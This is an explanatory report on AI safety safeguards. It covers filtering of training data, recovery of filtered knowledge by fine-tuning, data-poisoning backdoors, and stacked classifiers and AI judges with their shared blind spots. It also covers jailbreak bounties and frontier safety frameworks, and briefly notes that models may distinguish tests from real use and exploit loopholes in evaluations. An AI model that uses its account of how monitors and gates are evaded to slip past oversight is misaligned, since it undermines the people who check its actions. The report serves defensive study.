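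Filtering out whole documents discards useful text along with a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size.

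This experiment also tested whether filtering training data undermines refusal training, since a model that knows nothing of a dangerous subject might not recognise it well enough to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, models trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they still answered other questions. Models trained on document-filtered data did poorly, refusing many harmless requests too.

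Filtered knowledge can still come back, and the studies disagree about how easily:

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens after filtering, 13 million after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens after filtering, 2.09 million with suppression added |
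| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Less than $80 of computing after filtering |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biothreat-related biology | Resistance for up to 305 million tokens after filtering |

The figures for filtering in the first two rows differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, but they cannot be ranked because the experiments were set up differently. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Wikipedia. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used educational web pages, measured recovery on medical papers, and gave the attacker the fastest training settings found for each model. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes much of the confusion in this field to such differences, and tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering under the same rules.

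Glarou and Jaggi tried adding a second layer to the filter. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of reversed training on some of the removed medical documents. This made their largest model 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did. But restoring it still took only 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain it. The effect of model size is unclear. Their larger filtered models needed slightly less fine-tuning to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models were harder to restore.

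Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether missing knowledge explains the Deep Ignorance results. They made a change to the published weights that took little compute and left the models' outputs the same but affected how fast they learned. After 293 training steps, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the questions used for training. On new questions it scored 54%, compared with 45% without the change and 60% for the unfiltered model. The runs were too short to overturn the 10,000-step result, but they are a good reason not to treat resistance over a given number of steps as a guarantee.

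None of the filtered language models in these experiments had more than 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few more supplied in the prompt. Leading developers could test this, but they publish little. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it and how they checked the result.

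### Abilities that filters cannot cleanly remove

Filtering out hazardous text can also remove harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the Deep Ignorance classifier could catch 98% of hazardous biology text only at a precision of 44%, meaning that more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A stricter threshold would keep more useful text but miss more hazardous text. Removing text may also make a model perform worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which examines filters for quality rather than danger, found that when data is scarce, a language model can perform best when trained on unfiltered data.

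Filtering out medicine also made Glarou and Jaggi's largest model worse at questions in the neighbouring subject of biology, though the damage was only about a third as large as in medicine.

Coding is the standard example of an ability that a developer cannot filter out of the training data without losing something useful. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, and a model can learn that skill from ordinary code. A developer could remove hacking guides, but a model that programs well might work out much of their content. Removing enough code to prevent this would ruin the model for programmers, including those who defend networks.

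O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works less well on behaviour than on knowledge because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests does not depend on particular facts. In some studies, removing toxic text made models easier to attack. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting such text instead, for example as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is harmful.

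Another option is to let the model learn dangerous material but keep it in a removable part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which text on virology, for example, mainly trains a separate module. The developer can delete that module from the public version and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the material out of the training data. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations, while filtering needs a separate run for each.

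The experiment does not solve the problem of coding. One module covered research papers on cybersecurity, but nearly all ordinary code stayed in the main part of the model. The researchers also measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could attack software. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, says that none of the company's production models uses the method and that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

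### Planted documents

In data poisoning, someone plants text in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The planted behaviour may appear only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the attack less practical against larger models.

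For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

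Producing gibberish does little harm, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, claims the finding only for simple, low-stakes hidden behaviours. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the hidden behaviour, but developers cannot count on this effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted behaviours in AI agents survived ordinary post-training, although the planted text made up a much larger share of the data, 0.1% of tokens.

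Given this result, a filter that catches 95% of planted documents may not be good enough, because an attacker who plants 5,000 still gets 250 through. Screening may also fail against an unfamiliar method. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested one kind of poisoning that survived 11 defences applied to the data, and it recommends auditing the trained model as well.

Data providers therefore need to control the sources of their material as well as check its content. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Even a trusted website may carry material from outsiders, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) investigates poisoning by this route. Ideally, a provider should know who supplied each part of a page, not only which site it came from.

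### What data providers can do

The most basic measure is to document what a collection contains, how the provider gathered it, and what the provider has already removed. Provenance records add the source and date of each item and any later changes. Developers can use both to decide what to screen and to find the affected models if a source turns out to be corrupt. A provider can also withdraw a collection, as the non-profit LAION did with its image dataset LAION-5B, but developers may already hold copies.

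Providers can screen material before they supply it, using the same kinds of word lists and classifiers as developers. This saves every customer from repeating the work, but a document the provider misses reaches all of them, which is a common-cause failure. Developers should still run their own checks, preferably with a different method. Better tools may help both providers and developers. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that traces a model's hazardous knowledge to individual training tokens. In a test with 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data, removing the tenth that the software ranked most influential impaired the model's learning about 21 times as much as removing a random tenth.

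Licence terms can require customers to filter a dataset, forbid them to pass it on, or bar them from using it to train certain models. These terms give a provider some power over companies that want to obey the law, but they do little to stop someone who already intends to commit a crime or who can get the same data elsewhere.

Some researchers want to control who can obtain the most hazardous biological data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type is likely to add to a model's dangerous abilities. It also proposes rules for newly created data, which is easier to control than data already copied around the world.

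Maiwald and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this approach. When they withheld data on some families of viruses, their protein models got worse mainly at those families. Controls could therefore cover a small part of biology without restricting most research. But fine-tuning on the withheld data restored the lost performance, and most of the relevant protein data is already public. Withholding data may also achieve less than it appears to. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found signs that the genome model Evo 2 had learned something about what makes a virus harmful, even though its developers had excluded many viruses from its training data.

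Screening has by far the most direct evidence of these measures, but that evidence comes from researchers and developers filtering their own training data, not from providers serving many customers. None of these experiments tested whether documentation, provenance records or licence terms reduce harm. Access controls exist on a small scale. Researchers must register to download the hazardous-biology documents behind the Deep Ignorance word list, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the text they had filtered out. No one has measured the miss rate of either precaution.

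## Experiments on safeguards stacked around a model

A developer can put safeguards around a deployed model without changing its weights. Researchers can add or remove these safeguards without pretraining the model again, so they can compare one layer with two, or with the whole stack. Few have done so, and most published tests measure one safeguard by itself.

### The path of a request

An input classifier can score a chatbot user's question before the model starts to answer, and the system refuses if the score is above a set threshold. If the question passes, the model may still decline because of its refusal training. If it starts to answer, a monitor can check its activations at each token and an output classifier can score the text so far, and either can cut the answer off. Bengio and colleagues give a similar combination as an example of defence in depth. They rate content filters as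 very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks still get past them.

Chatbots display an answer while they are still producing it, so an output classifier has to predict from the first part of the answer whether the whole will be harmful. Stopping the answer partway does not undo what the user has already read.

A stricter threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so a blocking rate means little without the false-refusal rate at the same threshold. Adding layers has a similar effect, because any one layer can block a request, harmful or harmless.

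AI agents, which act through other software, need a further check because a single command can delete a company's database. A gate therefore examines each proposed action before it runs.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has the best-documented commercial stack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes input and output classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what it should block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then produced thousands of requests and answers of both kinds, software translated and reworded them, and the team trained the classifiers on the results. The team can cover a new danger by editing the list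 and generating new examples.

The main concern in these experiments was the universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works on most questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. This is why an imperfect defence may still prevent a disaster, but the calculation overstates the protection because a real attacker can try again or fill the gaps from other sources.

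Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, too much for a usable product.

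The team then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of the attacks succeeded with refusal training alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

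The evidence that the safeguards resist determined attackers comes from different systems than the evidence that their drawbacks are tolerable. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also took a random tenth of the prompts from the prototype's attackers and measured how many succeeded as they added each layer:

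| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped six-sevenths of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of what remained. The joint miss rate depends on these rates. The table does not give the output classifier's miss rate when used alone, so it cannot show whether the two classifiers fail independently. It probably also understates the effect of refusal training, because the attackers were already facing a model that refused plainly harmful requests and had little reason to submit any.

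In one report, the prototype's output classifier flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag, so the prototype at first seemed to have been beaten completely. No test of the classifier alone would have caught the error.

### The 2026 successor and its cost

The original classifiers scored requests and answers separately, but sometimes each looks harmless without the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute, so they tried a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier.

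In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

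They compared four designs, counting as a serious vulnerability any attack that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
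| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and easy to verify. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1%. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the payments between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. None of the paid participants found one for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and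 automated tools.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the original design refused 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

Two of the methods that defeated the original classifiers also lowered the model's score on a test of advanced science, from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. A layer that an attacker gets past can therefore still reduce the harm, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

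A cascade saves money by giving up some depth. In the final system, the second classifier never sees an exchange that the probe scored as safe, so it can't catch anything dangerous that the probe misses. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by setting the probe's threshold low enough to send about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, roughly a hundred times as much as the system finally refuses. This is sensible as long as the probe rarely gives a dangerous exchange a very low score. An attacker who learned how to get such scores would face one layer fewer.

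In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe and a small classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than a pair of separate classifiers that needed more compute. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, which suggests that reading the model's activations and reading its text catch partly different things. But the team weighted the two scores using the same exchanges it tested them on, and nobody in the test was attacking the combination. In an earlier study of monitors that need little compute, Anthropic advised against taking such figures at face value before attackers had had a chance to adapt.

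### Do AI judges miss the same dangerous actions?

In an October 2026 study of gates for AI agents, Yang reported how often two layers missed the same attack, which Cunningham and colleagues had not done. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow, and 180 as deserving only a warning. One gate was a list of 174 rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were general-purpose language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat.

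Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. Both missed the same 29 actions (5.2%), compared with about 1.1% expected if their misses had been independent. The rules were slightly worse than either judge, missing 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang calculates a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. By the product rule, n independent layers with miss rate g have a joint miss rate of gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate P gives

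n = ln P / ln g.

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n is 1.32, which means the second judge added about a third as much as an independent layer would. For the rules and one judge, g is 0.119 and P is 0.0125, so n is 2.06, about what two independent layers would give. The minimum value of n occurs when two layers overlap completely. It is 1 when their miss rates are equal and somewhat higher when they differ, so Yang reports it next to each value. For most of the pairs, this minimum was below 1.2.

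The results for larger stacks follow the same pattern. In this table, a judge that asked for human review instead of blocking an action counts as having missed it:

| Stack | Dangerous actions missed by every layer, out of 560 | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three judges from one company | 32 | 1.46 |
| Four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
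| Rules and four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules combined with any one judge missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. Using judges from different companies helped little. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as Anthropic's models overlapped with one another.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same thing in a different task. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent models, and the first five to 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel decided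 by majority, so the calculation would differ for a stack in which any layer can block, and people disagree on many of the questions. Even so, the result makes it less likely that Yang's finding applies only to agent actions.

A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to its value. Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the improved rules combined with any three of the judges caught no more dangerous actions than the old rules did in the same combination, because the judges already caught nearly all of the same actions. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a better filter that made its customers no safer. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had let through.

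### Limits of the agent study

The comparison favours the rules in one respect, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing failures on another. On the third collection, which covered subjects the rules did not target, they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. Even if its errors are independent of its partner's, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions its partner misses. On this collection, rules combined with a judge did better than pairs of judges in only one of twelve comparisons.

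Yang also tested the gates on risky commands that another research team had assembled. Every layer missed most of them, and the failures of the rules and judges were about midway between complete overlap and independence. The main results also do not prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang found no correlation between their failures, but a formal test of independence was inconclusive. The test's limits were fixed before most of the judges' verdicts were collected again.

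How the study treated human review changed five of its conclusions. The OpenAI judge flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if someone reviews the flagged actions and 9.8% if no one does. The quality of this layer therefore depends on whether the deployer provides reviewers, which the judge's developer may not know.

For 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to one Anthropic model, the service answered with an older version than the one requested, and in 36 of those the only sign was a log entry. This matters because miss rates can vary greatly between versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, under somewhat different conditions, missed 21 but raised far more false alarms. The difference between pairing two judges and pairing a judge with rules held despite these version changes, so it is more trustworthy than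 any single miss rate in the study.

The most important limit is that nobody tried to get past the gates. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, leaving only the judges to stop it.

### Seven safeguards under attack

A study published by Alotaibi and Ahmed in August 2026 did include an attacker. They protected two small open-weight models with seven safeguards. Five of these were two filters that look for unusual text, two probes at different depths of the model, and a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify requests and answers. The sixth was an instruction reminding the protected model to refuse harmful requests, and the seventh ran several slightly altered copies of each request and followed the majority of the responses. Automated attacks then tried to obtain 100 kinds of harmful answer, which the researchers call behaviours.

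They argue that the question of whether two safeguards fail together has three meanings, and that researchers have confused them:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is the tendency of the same behaviours to get past both safeguards when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each.
- *Prompt-level co-failure* is the tendency of both safeguards to miss the same prompt. The correlation formula for joint miss rates needs this quantity.
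- The *assembled-stack residual* is the share of behaviours that an attacker can obtain from the finished system, with every safeguard running.

A single prompt has to get past every layer in a stack of safeguards, so testing each layer separately does not show whether the stack is secure. Suppose a burglar can open one door with a crowbar and another with a lock pick, but neither tool opens both. Each door is vulnerable on its own, yet a burglar carrying only one tool cannot get through both if one stands behind the other.

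For behaviour-level co-vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much agreement to expect when safeguards contribute nothing. They ran the same attack three times, from different random starting points, against a model with no safeguards. The sets of behaviours obtained in these runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Some behaviours are easier to obtain than others, so any two attacks will tend to succeed on the easier ones.

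Of the 21 pairs of safeguards, the 15 that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five of these were above the baseline by at most 0.026, but the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094. The measurement was therefore too imprecise to distinguish any of the 15 pairs from the baseline or rank them by overlap. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations close to zero. This is not evidence of diversity, because the guard model blocked nearly everything in this test, and a result that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. The experiment therefore could not show that any pair was diverse.

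In the prompt-level results, one of the text filters and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 across 800 attack prompts, because neither blocked any of them. Without the unprotected model as a comparison, the two safeguards would have seemed to share a blind spot, when in fact they were idle. A high blocking rate can also be misleading. On the second protected model, a probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway.

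### What the assembled stack did

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack, it performed worse than expected from the separate tests. Without the guard model, the remaining six safeguards should have let through 47% of behaviours, the share that had defeated every one of them separately. Together they let through 57%. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so stacking helped, but by less than half as much as a developer would have calculated. The researchers also combined safeguards in four pairs, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

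Adding the guard model reduced the figure to about 2%, but the guard model alone let through only 3%. It let through 19% under a second kind of automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard model.

The false refusals were worse still. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests. The reminder to refuse changes the model's instructions, and the majority method changes the text it receives, so these two safeguards do more than accept or reject a request. Together they produced refusals that neither had produced alone.

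These numbers are not a reliable guide to commercial systems. The protected models, Vicuna and Llama 2, date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters. The main results come from Vicuna, which refuses so rarely that attackers usually succeed. On the stricter Llama 2, most of the correlations became too unstable to interpret, and the model refused half of the harmless requests even without added safeguards. Correlated failure is hardest to measure for strong safeguards because they seldom fail.

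### Difficulty or shared weakness

Neither study establishes why layers miss the same cases. Some cases may be hard for any safeguard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or the safeguards may share a flaw, perhaps from similar training data or from the protected model they all depend on. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts requests for review. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, adjusting for difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2.

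The two explanations are hard to separate because researchers usually judge a case difficult when other safeguards or models fail on it. If all of them share a flaw, the cases that exploit it will look difficult. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change the suspected common factor, such as the protected model, while keeping the safeguards the same.

Why two classifiers miss the same cases matters more to developers than to a deployer choosing between products, whose customers are affected by the joint miss rate whatever its cause. Different training data might remove a flaw that the classifiers share, but if the cases are simply hard, developers may need a safeguard that uses other information, such as an account's history or the customer's identity.

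### Choosing layers and testing them together

The evidence favours combining safeguards that work in different ways over adding more copies of one. Adding Yang's rules to a judge helped more than adding a second judge, Kohli's panel gained little from models beyond the fifth, and pairing a classifier with Anthropic's probe worked better than pairing it with another classifier. All three results fit the theory of design diversity, but none comes from a test in which attackers tried to defeat the combined safeguards.

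Besides working differently from the others, each safeguard has to stop a fair share of dangerous cases in the setting where the deployer will use it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards worked in several different ways, but most of them did nothing against the main attack. A bank might reasonably pair a fixed rule that no AI agent may transfer more than a certain sum with a model that checks each proposed transfer for signs of fraud. The rule would stop large thefts that the model missed, and the model would catch suspicious transfers below the limit. Two fraud-detecting models would cost more to run and would probably miss many of the same fraudulent requests.

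Even well-chosen layers need to be tested together by people or programs trying to defeat the complete system. Otherwise a developer can miss programming errors between layers, refusals that occur only when the layers are combined, and attacks tailored to the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that other researchers have defeated a whole pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. Testing each layer separately is still worth doing first, because it takes few resources and identifies layers that stop nothing.

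The company that assembles the stack has to arrange this test, since each supplier knows only how often its own product fails. Suppliers could help by publishing their results for each request in a common set, so that customers could see which requests more than one product misses before they buy.

Testing a product once is not enough, because the system can change during the product's life. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that putting the same safeguards in a different order makes a different system. A supplier may also change a model without telling its customers. Yang recommends logging which version of a model answered each call. A deployer that does this can at least tell when the stack it is running is no longer the one it tested.

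## Observations of AI services in use

The company that runs a public AI service keeps most of the records of how its safeguards work with real customers and attackers. Outsiders learn how well the layers of safeguards work from what companies publish and from their own attempts to bypass them.

### Safeguards switched on as a precaution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold for them at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they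 had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the safeguards, so it turned them on and continued testing.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The companies described tighter security, controls on the deployed product and real-time monitoring. Anthropic's account lists these layers:

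| Layer | What Anthropic does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Blocks a narrow range of answers, at first only about biological weapons | A few jailbreaks still work, and some legitimate requests fail |
| Offline monitoring | Reviews past conversations with more powerful tools | Finds misuse only afterwards, and privacy rules restrict what it can keep |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks | Finders may prefer to keep or sell them |
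| Threat intelligence | Has contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks | Misses methods that attackers keep to themselves |
| Rapid response | Retrains the classifiers on many variants of a new jailbreak | Takes days to weeks, and helps less against unfamiliar attacks |
| User vetting | Exempts approved organisations from some classifier blocks | Leaves these customers with one layer fewer |
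| Security of the weights | Limits how fast data can leave its systems, controls the software on staff computers, and requires two people to authorise some actions | Aims to stop non-state attackers, not governments |

Only the classifiers and the model's own refusals can stop an answer as the model writes it. Anthropic learns of successful jailbreaks through monitoring, the bug bounty and threat intelligence, and then closes the gap through rapid response. The harm a jailbreak does therefore depends partly on how long it keeps working. Making a weapon would take repeated help over a long period, so closing the gap within days could still ruin the attempt. A fix that fast would do little against a harm that takes one conversation, such as writing a convincing scam letter.

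Anthropic lets some customers use its models without these classifiers, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that the classifiers would block. To qualify, an organisation must show that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic still monitors these customers and can turn the classifiers back on. The same classifiers and vetting rules apply when customers reach the model through another company's platform, although offline monitoring and rapid response differ somewhat on those platforms.

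### Two layers on paper, one in practice

By late 2026, developers were describing safeguards against more than biological weapons. The outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that OpenAI's system card for its November models covers cyberattacks and the risk of AI systems improving themselves, as well as biological weapons. A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards. This one has separate parts on safety training, resistance to jailbreaks and real-time safeguards.

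One safeguard can hide the failure of another, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received early access to several versions of the model on 26 October. In one test, it measured whether the model would help someone get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every request. With the biological classifiers turned off, an early version refused only 2.1% of them, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused them all. The classifiers had hidden the fact that this version's refusal training had almost no effect on the task.

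Testing only the finished product would have given a perfect score. Rasmussen's warning about defences that fail without visible effect applies here, as does the advice to test each layer by itself. The failure could have mattered in use because attackers sometimes get past classifiers and developers switch them off for approved customers. The model was also highly capable. SecureBio found that it scored about 61% on a virology test, counting only the questions it answered, while experts scored 21.6%.

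SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers, and released the model on 17 November. The episode is good evidence for giving outside testers access to separate layers, but weaker evidence that the refusals now work generally, because the retest used the same task that SecureBio had reported to OpenAI.

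### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 followed its frontier safety framework, a published policy on how a company will test and control its most capable models. Such a policy mainly commits the company to applying stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. In Anthropic's policy, the threshold for help with weapons triggers both the product safeguards and the protection of the weights. Another threshold covers a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or dramatically speed up AI development.

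Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Their February 2026 edition also gives the number as 12. The frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. They commonly state how the company will test for dangerous abilities, which results will trigger action, how it will protect its models' weights, and what it may do in response, from restricting access to pausing development.

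If a company publishes its conditions in advance, along with what it will do if a model meets them, it will find it harder to argue under pressure to release the model that a worrying result is acceptable. But somebody still has to decide whether the model has met a condition, which can be difficult, as it was with Opus 4. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a company may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

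The frameworks also seldom define how much risk is acceptable or connect a model's abilities to the harm they might cause. Most of the measures are voluntary. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content so that others can recognise it, and worst on protecting model weights. These priorities are poorly suited to preventing catastrophic misuse, because stealing the weights bypasses most of the other layers.

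Anthropic has also weakened its strongest promise. In 2025 it described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A serious argument for dropping them is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous models from developers with weaker safeguards. But a pause is the fallback for when the other safeguards are not ready, and without a firm commitment, the company has to decide whether to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

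### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

Developers' own figures show slow improvement against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell slightly over time, but skilled attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. In one public contest, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks.

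The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with the developers' cooperation, measures how much work an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers found one for every system they had examined, and that the jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. However, the effort needed had risen sharply for the best-defended systems. In tests of biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart, a known method defeated the first in 10 minutes, while the second took over seven hours and required a new method.

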